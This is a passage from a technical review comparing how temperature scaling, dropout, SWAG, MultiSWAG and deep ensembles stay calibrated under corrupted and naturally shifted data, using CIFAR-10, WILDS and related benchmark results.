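| Corrupted | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The temperature fitted on clean images removes all of the calibration error on those images, but only reduces the error on corrupted images from 35 points to 24. A temperature of 7.4 would correct the calibration on corrupted images but make the network severely underconfident on clean ones. No single temperature works for both, because corruption reduced accuracy much more than it reduced the logits. Someone with labelled corrupted images could fit a second temperature, but would also need to know which temperature to use for each new image.

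### Advertising data and handwritten digits

In another test by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling did active harm. The Criteo dataset contains 37 million examples of online advertisements, and the task is to predict whether the user clicked. Each example has 13 numerical features and 26 categorical ones. To create shift, they replaced each categorical feature with a random value at some fixed probability, which roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time. The medians over the shifted versions were:

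| Score | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.577 | 0.552 |
| Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| ECE | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling made all three scores worse, probably because the fitted temperature was below 1. The NLL is good evidence for this. A very high temperature pushes every prediction towards 50-50, which has an NLL of 0.693. Because the loss is convex in 1/T, no temperature above 1 can raise it beyond the larger of 0.693 and the unscaled loss of 0.788. Only a temperature below 1 could have raised it to 0.829, assuming that the two medians come from the same level of shift. The network must have been underconfident on the validation data, so temperature scaling raised its confidence, which was the wrong correction for the shifted data.

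The ensemble wasn't the best on every metric for this dataset either. Dropout had a lower ECE, and a better Brier score when the probability of replacing a feature was above 60%. But at that level of corruption, none of the methods did much better than a predictor that ignores its input. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click gives an NLL of about 0.56 and a Brier score of 0.375. The ensemble's median scores are only slightly better, and dropout's NLL is worse.

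Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST's handwritten digits or shifted them sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original test images but the best Brier score under strong shift. That ranking did not hold on the larger image datasets, and Ovadia and colleagues warn against using MNIST to predict rankings there. Their text and genomics tests rely largely on inputs from outside the trained classes, as does their finding that temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on images from outside those classes. These results are therefore relevant to OOD detection.

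### Capacity and ensemble size

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its better results could be due simply to its size. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters in each layer, both with and without dropout. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones.

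This is useful evidence, but the wider network is still smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters doubles both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, so the wider network has about four times as many weights as the original, while the ensemble has ten times as many. Still, if capacity were the main reason for the ensemble's lead, a fourfold increase should have produced at least some of the benefit.

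An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain in Brier score that ten gave, even on blurred images, so the realistic alternative to SWAG on corrupted data is an ensemble of about five.

### MultiSWAG against ensembles with ten training runs

A year later, Wilson and Izmailov repeated the CIFAR-10 part of this benchmark with methods based on SWAG. They used PreResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, and nearly the same corruptions, leaving out frost because they had trouble generating the images. They used ten independent training runs each for a deep ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG. MultiSWAG drew 20 samples per run, so it averaged the predictions of 200 networks for each image, while the ensemble and MultiSWA averaged those of ten.

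MultiSWAG had the best NLL overall, and its lead over the ensemble was largest under strong corruption. It also had a better ECE than the other two methods at the higher strengths. Under light corruption, its NLL advantage was mostly limited to cases with few training runs. Wilson and Izmailov present these results as plots, so exact margins are hard to give.

MultiSWA also beat the ensemble, especially under strong corruption. This may be the more useful result in practice, because MultiSWA makes no more passes per image than an ordinary ensemble. Part of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore comes from the averaged weights, and the rest comes from sampling around them, which takes 20 times the computation per image.

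In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg credit MultiSWAG with closing much of the gap between SWAG and deep ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10, MultiSWAG even outperformed the deep ensemble when both had the same number of training runs.

Jordahn's group later found that, with ten members, ordinary ensembles rank ahead of ensembles of SWAG models. This seems to contradict MultiSWAG's advantage under corruption, but the ranking comes from uncorrupted test data, where sampling around each of ten networks may lower confidence too far. Under strong corruption even an ensemble remains overconfident, so lowering confidence further plausibly helps. The ECE results fit this explanation, because MultiSWAG's advantage appeared at the higher corruption strengths. Neither group tuned the temperature of the averaged predictions, which would be the obvious test.

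### One SWAG run against five networks

MultiSWAG needs as many training runs as an ensemble, so its results don't show whether SWAG can replace one. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2021) mainly tests a new method, but it also compares SWAG with dropout and a five-network ensemble. The experiments used ResNet-18, a residual network with 11.2 million weights, and averaged 16 samples for SWAG and 16 passes for dropout. The scores are means over three repetitions.

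| Corruption strength | NLL: single network | NLL: dropout | NLL: SWAG | NLL: ensemble | ECE: single network | ECE: dropout | ECE: SWAG | ECE: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
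| 4 | 2.57 | 2.28 | 1.95 | 1.56 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 2.71 | 2.31 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

SWAG is slightly worse than the single network on clean images and barely better at strength 1. From strength 3 on, it clearly improves the NLL, closing about 60% of the gap between the single network and the ensemble. It improves calibration much less. At strength 5 it closes less than a third of the gap in ECE, and its confidence still differs from its accuracy by 27 percentage points on average.

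Even that improvement in ECE seems to come from better accuracy and not from lower confidence. If a method is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. That is a fairly safe assumption at strength 5, and it gives these estimates, which rounding could shift by a point or so:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, strength 5 | Confidence, strength 5 |
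|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92% | 98% | 60% | 91% |
| Dropout | 92% | 96% | 60% | 88% |
| SWAG | 89% | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| Ensemble of five | 94% | 95% | 63% | 80% |

At strength 5, SWAG is as confident as the single network but scores better because it is more accurate. It is even slightly more accurate than the ensemble. Between clean images and strength 5, the ensemble's confidence drops by about 15 points, compared with 5 to 8 points for the other methods. Its accuracy drops by 31 points, so even the ensemble's confidence falls only about half as much as it should.

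The result is disappointing for SWAG. On STL-10, its sampling had improved ECE substantially while hardly changing accuracy.

SWAG's accuracy on clean images suggests that Daxberger and colleagues tested a weak version of it. It was three points less accurate than the single network, a far larger drop than the residual networks lost through sampling in the 2019 experiments. They did use validation data to tune the strength of its prior, which pulls the weights towards zero. But SWAG's results also depend on the learning rate and on how long the checkpoints are collected, and a poor choice of either could explain the loss.

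### A Gaussian that beat the ensemble

The method that Daxberger and colleagues were proposing is also a Gaussian around one trained network, yet it did much better than SWAG. It treats only 42,438 of the weights as uncertain, about 0.4% of the total, and keeps the rest fixed. With so few weights, it can store a full covariance matrix instead of SWAG's low-rank substitute. It doesn't sample networks either. A linear approximation to the network gives a variance $s_k^2(x)$ for each logit, and each logit is then divided by a number that depends on that variance:

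$$p_k(x) \approx \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{z_k(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,s_k^2(x)}}\right)$$

This works like a temperature that rises when the network's weights leave the answer uncertain. At corruption strength 5 it had an NLL of 1.47 and an ECE of 0.16, compared with 1.88 and 0.17 for the ensemble. At strength 1 the two were about level, and on clean images the ensemble was better (0.21 against 0.27). Daxberger and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 55 networks, but the log-likelihood levelled off at around 15 networks and didn't catch up under strong corruption.

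They had tuned the width of their Gaussian on validation data, while the ensemble had no such adjustment. Tuning the ensemble's temperature probably wouldn't have changed much, though, because its ECE on clean images was already only 0.01. Using one Gaussian around one solution therefore can't by itself explain SWAG's poor calibration in this experiment. The Gaussian's shape and width also matter, as does the method used to turn it into probabilities.

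The method's covariance matrix takes about 7 gigabytes. Each prediction also needs a separate backward pass through the network for every class, which is impractical with ImageNet's thousand classes.

SWAG beat the ensemble on rotated MNIST digits. At 60 degrees of rotation, Daxberger and colleagues measured an NLL of 2.95 for SWAG, 3.60 for the ensemble and 4.29 for the single network. The ECEs were 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48. Accuracy again explains much of the difference, since SWAG got 47% of these digits right and the ensemble 39%. The warning about MNIST rankings applies here too. At the largest rotations, the labels also become doubtful, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

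### Differences between the two SWAG experiments

Wilson and Izmailov found that SWAG's sampling improves on a strong ensemble, while Daxberger and colleagues found that it performs much worse than one. Counting the training runs each method used makes the two results easier to reconcile.

| | Wilson and Izmailov | Daxberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PreResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Training runs, SWAG method | 10 | 1 |
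| Training runs, ensemble | 10 | 5 |
| Networks averaged, SWAG method | 200 | 16 |
| Networks averaged, ensemble | 10 | 5 |
| SWAG settings | Reused from PreResNet-164 in the 2019 paper | Prior strength tuned on validation data |
| NLL under strong corruption | SWAG method better | Ensemble better |

With equal numbers of training runs, SWAG's sampling helped under strong corruption in both experiments. One SWAG run beat one ordinary network, and ten SWAG runs beat ten. However, one SWAG run did not beat five ordinary networks on corrupted CIFAR-10. This is roughly consistent with Ashukha's results on clean CIFAR-10 images, where SWAG with ten samples performed as well as an ensemble of 1.5 to 2.9 networks.

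The architectures and settings probably also matter. PreResNet-20 is a much smaller network than ResNet-18, despite having two more layers, and its SWAG settings came from a deeper network of the same family, where they had worked well. Neither experiment varied SWAG's learning rate, which affects the width of the Gaussian, under corruption. This is a gap in the evidence because a rate that is right for clean images may be too low for corrupted ones, just as a temperature fitted on clean images is.

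### Corruption tests from 2026

Two tests from 2026 compare dropout with ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10, but neither includes SWAG. The most recent evidence on SWAG is the 2023 benchmark by Seligmann's group, which includes corrupted CIFAR-10 alongside naturally shifted data.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* follows the protocol of the 2019 benchmark at the strongest corruption level, with ResNet-18 networks and five random seeds. The single network had an NLL of 2.545 and an ECE of 0.323, dropout had 2.054 and 0.251, and an ensemble of four had 1.682 and 0.206. The ensemble and dropout were equally accurate to within the uncertainty (57.5% and 57.8%), so accuracy can't explain the ensemble's lead over dropout. The same calculation as before puts average confidence at 88% for the single network, 83% for dropout and 78% for the ensemble. The ensemble did better because it was less overconfident,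 though its confidence was still far higher than its accuracy.

The other test, in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026), gave the opposite order. It also used ResNet-18, and corrupted the images with Gaussian noise. At noise strengths 3 and 5, dropout had lower NLL and ECE than an ensemble of five networks. Both methods used five passes per image and took about the same time to predict, but the ensemble took four times as long to train.

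This is an exception to the usual ranking, but it covers only one type of corruption, and dropout's result comes from a single random seed. The dropout rate of 0.2 was also higher than in the SWAG comparisons. Training with that much dropout makes a network less sensitive to random disturbances in its internal signals, so it may help more with random noise in the image than with blur or fog. The results from Sarhangzadeh and colleagues don't test that explanation, but they show why a ranking based on one corruption shouldn't be generalized to all 16.

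The networks in these studies differ too much for a direct comparison of their scores. A rough alternative is to ask how far each method reduced the NLL of the single network in its own study:

| Study and test | Temperature scaling | Dropout | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, CIFAR-10, median | 22% | 31% | not tested | 42% (10 networks) |
| Ovadia and colleagues, ImageNet, median | 3% | 5% worse | not tested | 16% (10 networks) |
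| Daxberger and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strength 3 | not tested | 15% | 25% | 41% (5 networks) |
| Daxberger and colleagues, CIFAR-10, strength 5 | not tested | 11% | 24% | 38% (5 networks) |
| *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, CIFAR-10, strength 5 | not tested | 19% | not tested | 34% (4 networks) |

The ensemble's reduction on CIFAR-10 is similar in all three studies, at 34% to 42%. Dropout's reduction varies much more, which is unsurprising because it depends heavily on the dropout rate and on where dropout is applied in the network.

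SWAG's 24% to 25% is close to the 22% that temperature scaling achieved with far less computation in the 2019 benchmark. SWAG compares less well on ECE, which it reduced by only 17% at strength 3, while temperature scaling reduced the median by 61% in that benchmark. These figures come from different networks, and the one direct comparison under shift, on STL-10, clearly favoured SWAG. But neither corruption experiment with SWAG included a temperature-scaled network, so it is still uncertain whether a single SWAG run beats a temperature-scaled network on corrupted images.

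## Results on naturally shifted data

In practice, data usually shift for reasons such as a camera being installed in a new place, a hospital buying a different scanner or new customers writing reviews. These shifts are harder to create and compare than blur or noise, which a program can add to images at any strength. The largest test of SWAG on natural shifts is the 2023 benchmark by Seligmann and colleagues, which compared it with dropout, deep ensembles and MultiSWAG on six tasks from the WILDS collection. The benchmark didn't include temperature scaling, so the evidence on that method comes from other studies.

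### The six tasks

| Dataset | Task | Source of the shift | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo (182 classes) | New camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Classify land or building use in a satellite image (62 classes) | Images from different years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received (1,139 classes) | New laboratory batches | ResNet-50 |
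| PovertyMap | Predict an area's wealth from satellite images | New countries | ResNet-18 |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Comments mentioning particular demographic groups | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a product review | New reviewers | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues trained the PovertyMap networks from random weights and fine-tuned all the others from pretrained weights. Ensembles had five members, or four on CivilComments. SWAG and dropout averaged ten predictions per input. SWAG had no learning-rate schedule of its own, which matters because the learning rate affects the width of its Gaussian.

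To reduce training compute on most tasks, the researchers trained only one more network than a single ensemble needs and formed several ensembles by leaving out a different network each time. Any two five-member ensembles formed this way share four members, so the published 95% intervals for ensembles are probably too narrow.

They excluded a seventh dataset, Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals, because a comparison on it would have revealed little about uncertainty methods. Most of the accuracy lost on the new slides came from batch normalization, whose stored statistics did not match the new images. When the network computed these statistics from the test images instead, the accuracy gap between familiar and new slides disappeared.

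### Image classification

These are the results on the shifted test sets. A negative signed ECE means overconfidence.

| Dataset | Score | Single network | Dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Accuracy | 70.8% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 75.2% | 76.2% |
| | NLL | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.140 | −0.138 | −0.117 | −0.015 | −0.033 |
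| FMoW, all regions | Accuracy | 51.8% | 51.5% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| | NLL | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.15 | 2.14 | 2.02 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.353 | −0.349 | −0.327 | −0.128 | −0.124 |
| FMoW, worst region | Accuracy | 31.0% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| | NLL | 5.44 | 5.40 | 4.91 | 3.45 | 3.24 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.526 | −0.520 | −0.500 | −0.271 | −0.270 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
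| | NLL | 7.20 | 7.50 | 7.55 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.262 | −0.288 | −0.301 | −0.061 | −0.078 |

The two ensembles, which use several training runs, have the best score in every row, mostly by a wide margin. A uniform guess over the 1,139 treatments in RxRx1 has an NLL of 7.04, and the single network, dropout and SWAG all scored worse than that on new laboratory batches. They also scored worse than a uniform guess in the worst region of FMoW, where guessing has an NLL of 4.13. Both ensembles did better than guessing in both cases.

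Seligmann and colleagues make the broader claim that, on these three tasks, every ensembled method was more accurate and better calibrated than any method applied to a single run. Their tables contain some exceptions among the methods not shown here. In the worst region of FMoW, for example, an ensemble of Laplace approximations was less accurate than the single network. On RxRx1, some forms of variational inference had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble, but their accuracy was so low that they were nearly useless. One had an ECE of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.3%.

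A single SWAG run improved NLL on two of the three tasks, but much less than a deep ensemble did. It closed 44% of the NLL gap between the single network and the deep ensemble on iWildCam and 26% on FMoW. It made both NLL and calibration worse on RxRx1.

Signed ECE is accuracy minus average confidence, so the table also shows whether each method improved its calibration by raising accuracy or lowering confidence. On iWildCam, the deep ensemble raised accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered confidence by 8.1, from 84.8% to 76.7%. SWAG raised accuracy by 2.5 points and left confidence almost unchanged at 85.0%, so its better calibration there came entirely from higher accuracy. On RxRx1, SWAG's confidence was four points higher than the single network's. The sampled networks evidently didn't disagree enough to lower the average confidence, which suggests that the Gaussian was too narrow.

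MultiSWAG was more overconfident than the plain ensemble on iWildCam and RxRx1 but level with it on FMoW, although Seligmann and colleagues describe the greater overconfidence as a general pattern. MultiSWAG still had a lower NLL than the ensemble on iWildCam and FMoW. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the effect of using five training runs instead of one.

Averaging several runs can also lower confidence too far. On iWildCam, a single Laplace approximation was overconfident by about five points, and an ensemble of them was underconfident by about five. The ensemble was more accurate but hardly better calibrated.

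On iWildCam, the published figures for the deep ensemble, MultiSWAG and the dropout ensemble are almost identical for familiar and new cameras. The deep ensemble's accuracy is 75.2% in both tables, while the single network's falls from 81.3% on familiar cameras to 70.8% on new ones. The three methods' familiar-camera figures probably come from the wrong test set, through a copying or evaluation error, so the paper's remark that ensembles were less accurate than single models on familiar cameras is best ignored. The ensemble of Laplace approximations, which doesn't have this problem, reached 83.6% on familiar cameras.

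### Predicting wealth from satellite images

Models predict a number on PovertyMap, so Seligmann and colleagues measured calibration through prediction intervals. A calibrated model's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Their quantile calibration error averages the gap between nominal and observed coverage over ten such levels, and a model whose intervals never contained the true value would score about 0.5.

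| | Single network | Dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile calibration error, new countries | 0.382 | 0.316 | 0.386 | 0.283 | 0.280 |
| Average log-likelihood, new countries | −11.9 | −6.9 | −12.6 | −6.1 | −6.0 |

All five methods were badly overconfident, partly because they all fixed the standard deviation of each network's prediction at 0.1. A single network had learned this value in training when the standard deviation was not fixed. On new countries, a single network's typical error was about 0.52, so the intervals were around five times too narrow before any averaging. A method could widen them only if its networks' predictions differed.

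SWAG's networks made nearly the same predictions. The paper reports two likelihoods, one that averages the networks' probabilities for each image and one that scores each network on the whole test set before averaging. The two are equal if the networks are identical. For SWAG they were −12.55 and −12.62, whereas for dropout they were −6.87 and −12.18. SWAG was therefore little more than a single network here, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary network. The correlations between predicted and actual wealth ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, with intervals of more than 0.07 either way, which are too wide to rank the methods.

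### Two text tasks where ensembling gave almost nothing

| Dataset | Score | Single network | Dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, all comments | Accuracy | 91.6% | 91.8% | 87.7% | 91.6% | 90.1% |
| | NLL | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.204 | 0.388 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.012 | +0.006 | +0.152 | −0.010 | +0.184 |
| CivilComments, worst group | Accuracy | 42.0% | 32.6% | 44.8% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
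| | NLL | 1.455 | 1.391 | 0.872 | 1.416 | 0.819 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.353 | −0.417 | −0.184 | −0.349 | −0.183 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | Accuracy | 65.5% | 65.7% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| | NLL | 0.815 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.067 | −0.019 | +0.031 | −0.058 | +0.040 |

On these tasks, an ensemble of four or five networks gave nearly the same predictions as a single network. In the worst group of CivilComments, the ensemble's signed ECE was −0.349, compared with −0.353 for the single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in the same loss basin. They also note that both tasks use DistilBERT, so the failure may be limited to that model.

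SWAG was the least confident of the single-run methods, and according to the paper's abstract, it had the best calibration on text. Its results on the worst group of CivilComments seem to support this, since its calibration error there was just over half the single network's. However, the results for all comments suggest a less favorable explanation for that lower error.

| CivilComments | Confidence, all comments | Confidence, worst group | Difference |
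|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.8% | 77.3% | 15.5 points |
| SWAG | 72.5% | 63.2% | 9.3 points |

SWAG lowered confidence by 20 points over all comments, where the single network was already well calibrated, but by only 14 points in the group where the single network was badly wrong. Averaging is supposed to do the opposite. Over all comments, SWAG's average confidence was 72.5%, while 87.7% of its predictions were right. A higher temperature could probably have had much the same effect without losing four points of accuracy, though nobody tested this.

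On Amazon, SWAG had half the calibration error of the single network but a worse NLL, because it was less accurate. SWAG was already underconfident by 4.7 points on familiar reviewers, and the shift to new reviewers reduced this underconfidence. Dropout was better than SWAG on all three Amazon scores, with no extra training. Applying SWAG only to the last layer avoided the loss of accuracy and gave an NLL of 0.802, about the same as the deep ensemble's.

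SWAG's Gaussian was too wide in the text results but too narrow on RxRx1 and PovertyMap. This may be because of when the checkpoints were collected. On CivilComments, SWAG collected them during the last two of only three epochs, when the network was probably still learning. If so, the distance between checkpoints would reflect training progress as well as random movement around a solution.

### Corrupted CIFAR-10 again

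Seligmann and colleagues also ran tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a 20-layer residual network trained from scratch and, for SWAG, 50 samples per prediction. SWAG did far better in these tests than in the earlier corruption experiment by Daxberger's group.

| Corruption | Score | Single network | Dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy | 92.5% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
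| | NLL | 0.296 | 0.216 | 0.250 | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.045 | +0.007 | +0.042 | +0.003 | +0.099 |
| Strength 3 | Accuracy | 80.5% | 77.7% | 80.6% | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| | NLL | 0.863 | 0.733 | 0.593 | 0.518 | 0.556 |
| | Signed ECE | −0.128 | −0.047 | +0.031 | −0.027 | +0.117 |
| Strength 5 | Accuracy | 68.9% | 62.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| | NLL | 1.494 | 1.312 | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.841 |
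| | Signed ECE | −0.217 | −0.141 | −0.012 | −0.075 | +0.082 |

At strength 5, the highest level, one SWAG run had an ordinary ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.075 for the deep ensemble. Their NLLs were equal within the reported uncertainty, even though the ensemble was almost four points more accurate. This is the best result under shift for a single SWAG run in any comparison with ensembles.

SWAG's good calibration at strength 5 is less impressive alongside its results at the other levels. It was underconfident on clean images and at strengths 1 and 3, with calibration errors of three to five points. Stronger corruption raised its confidence relative to its accuracy until the two nearly matched at strength 5. At strength 6, it would presumably have been overconfident. The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images and became less so as corruption increased. It would be fairer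 to compare how far each method's confidence fell as its accuracy fell.

| From clean images to strength 5 | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.6 points | 6.4 points | 27% |
| Dropout | 29.8 points | 15.0 points | 50% |
| Deep ensemble | 21.1 points | 13.3 points | 63% |
| SWAG | 22.5 points | 17.1 points | 76% |
| MultiSWAG | 21.2 points | 19.5 points | 92% |

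By this measure SWAG still did better than the ensemble, so its low ECE at strength 5 wasn't only luck. MultiSWAG did best of all. It had the worst calibration of the five on clean images, but its confidence fell nearly in step with its accuracy, leaving it 8 to 12 points underconfident at every level. An error this steady is easy to correct, and a temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, might leave MultiSWAG close to calibrated at every strength. Seligmann's group didn't try this combination, which could be the best available for corrupted images.

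On clean images, MultiSWAG's NLL was much worse than the plain ensemble's, which fits the later ranking by Jordahn's group.

### Why the two corruption experiments disagree about SWAG

In Daxberger's experiment, SWAG's confidence fell by only about 5 points while its accuracy fell by about 25, and a five-network ensemble clearly did better. The width of the Gaussian most likely explains why this result differs from Seligmann's. Even on clean images, Daxberger's SWAG was overconfident by about seven points, while Seligmann's was underconfident by four. Wider sampling makes the sampled networks disagree more, which hurts somewhat on clean images but helps on badly corrupted ones.

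*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) tested SWAG on a climate model, multiplying SWAG's variance by factors from 1 to 64 and leaving everything else unchanged. Raising the factor from 16 to 64 increased the share of true values inside the predicted intervals from 32% to 61%, made the intervals more than twice as wide and increased the prediction error by about 1%. Even at 64, SWAG was less well calibrated than the method the paper proposes. SWAG's calibration can therefore depend heavily on the variance scale, and two papers that both report SWAG results may have tested very different amounts of randomness.

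The normalization layers also differed. Seligmann's CIFAR-10 network used a type that doesn't rely on measurements stored during training. Such measurements can fail badly under shift, as the Camelyon17 results showed. At strength 5, Seligmann's single network was 69% accurate, compared with an estimated 60% for Daxberger's. Daxberger's group also used a much larger network and 16 samples instead of 50. With so many differences, the published results aren't enough to identify the cause.

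The natural-shift results are closer to Daxberger's. On iWildCam, FMoW and RxRx1, SWAG closed at most 19% of the gap in ECE between a single network and an ensemble.

### Closeness to a Monte Carlo reference

Seligmann and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test how well each method approximates Bayesian averaging. Other researchers had already run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on this network. This procedure takes a great deal of computation, but it draws weights from the Bayesian posterior itself if it runs for long enough. Seligmann and colleagues compared each method's class probabilities with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They also counted how often the two predicted the same class.

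| | Single network | Dropout | SWAG | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, clean | 0.172 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.107 |
| Total variation, strength 5 | 0.390 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.310 | 0.228 |
| Same class, clean | 90.6% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Same class, strength 5 | 68.3% | 72.5% | 69.9% | 71.8% | 74.0% |

SWAG's probabilities were closer to the reference's than the ensemble's were, both on clean images and under the strongest corruption, but the ensemble's predicted classes matched the reference's more often. SWAG seems to reproduce the reference's lower confidence better than it reproduces the reference's predicted classes.

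Being close to the Monte Carlo reference doesn't in itself make a method better for a user. At strength 5, the reference run was only 59.2% accurate and had an NLL of 1.225, worse than SWAG, the ensemble and MultiSWAG. It was underconfident by almost seven points on clean images, which is part of why the underconfident methods resemble it. Seligmann and colleagues also mention a criticism that its separate chains agree poorly with one another, so it may represent the true posterior poorly. The comparison is useful mainly as evidence that ensembles don't owe their success to approximating the Bayesian average better than SWAG does, since their approximation was no better, at least by total variation.

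### Temperature scaling under natural shift

*Laplace Redux* (2021) tested temperature scaling on WILDS, with temperatures fitted on in-distribution validation data, but its results can't reliably fill the missing temperature-scaling column. Its ensembles consisted of networks supplied with the benchmark, which were trained differently, and Seligmann's group warns that its own results aren't directly comparable with those in *Laplace Redux*.

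*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) provides a better comparison because it includes SWA, SWAG, MultiSWAG, deep ensembles and temperature scaling. It tested networks that assign sleep stages on five groups of recordings unlike the training data. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of a single network only marginally. SWAG was better than SWA on every average score under shift, and MultiSWAG was better than MultiSWA. MultiSWAG ranked first overall on both classification and predictive likelihood.

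This matters because most earlier work lacked an SWA baseline. On the sleep data, sampling improved on weight averaging alone, which agrees with the 2019 STL-10 results. The ranking of the ensembles is less certain because they again share members, and the authors warn that this makes the spread small.

Temperature scaling did no better on satellite images obscured by cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large pretrained models for satellite data, one model had an ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud before scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers fitted the temperature on clear images only. Ensembles of classifiers trained on top of the pretrained model helped somewhat, but a large error remained. Testing at graded levels of cloud is closer to a corruption test than to a shift such as a new hospital or camera, so this result mainly extends the earlier ones to newer models.

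### Scaling the members or scaling the average

A user can combine an ensemble with temperature scaling either by calibrating each network and then averaging their predictions, or by averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. Calibrating each network first is usually worse on ordinary test data.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove why. If the members are calibrated, the usual limit on an ensemble's confidence equals their average accuracy:

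$$\text{confidence of ensemble} \;\le\; \text{average confidence of members} \;=\; \text{average accuracy of members}$$

Ensembles are normally more accurate than their members. An ensemble of calibrated networks must then be underconfident, with accuracy higher than its confidence. If the ensemble were also calibrated, it couldn't be more accurate than its members, and there would be little reason to build it.

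For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out how strong the effect is. Let Y be 1 if the first class is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of that class. They define a score that is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one:

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

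For the average $\bar p$ of K members with equal weights, their result can be written as

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{DC}(p_k) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)\bigr]$$

The last term is twice the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over the data. If those probabilities typically have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging lowers the score by 0.02. The average of two calibrated members that differ at all is therefore never calibrated. The formula applies to any averaged predictions, including samples from SWAG or dropout.

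Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with the full training set:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, no scaling | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members before averaging raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.059 to 0.132, while scaling after averaging lowered it to 0.034. The same overshoot occurred with SWAG and dropout when training used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 0.033 for individual SWAG samples to 0.055 for their average, and from 0.049 to 0.091 for dropout. SWAG is therefore unlikely to improve the calibration of networks trained with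 mixup unless a temperature is also applied.

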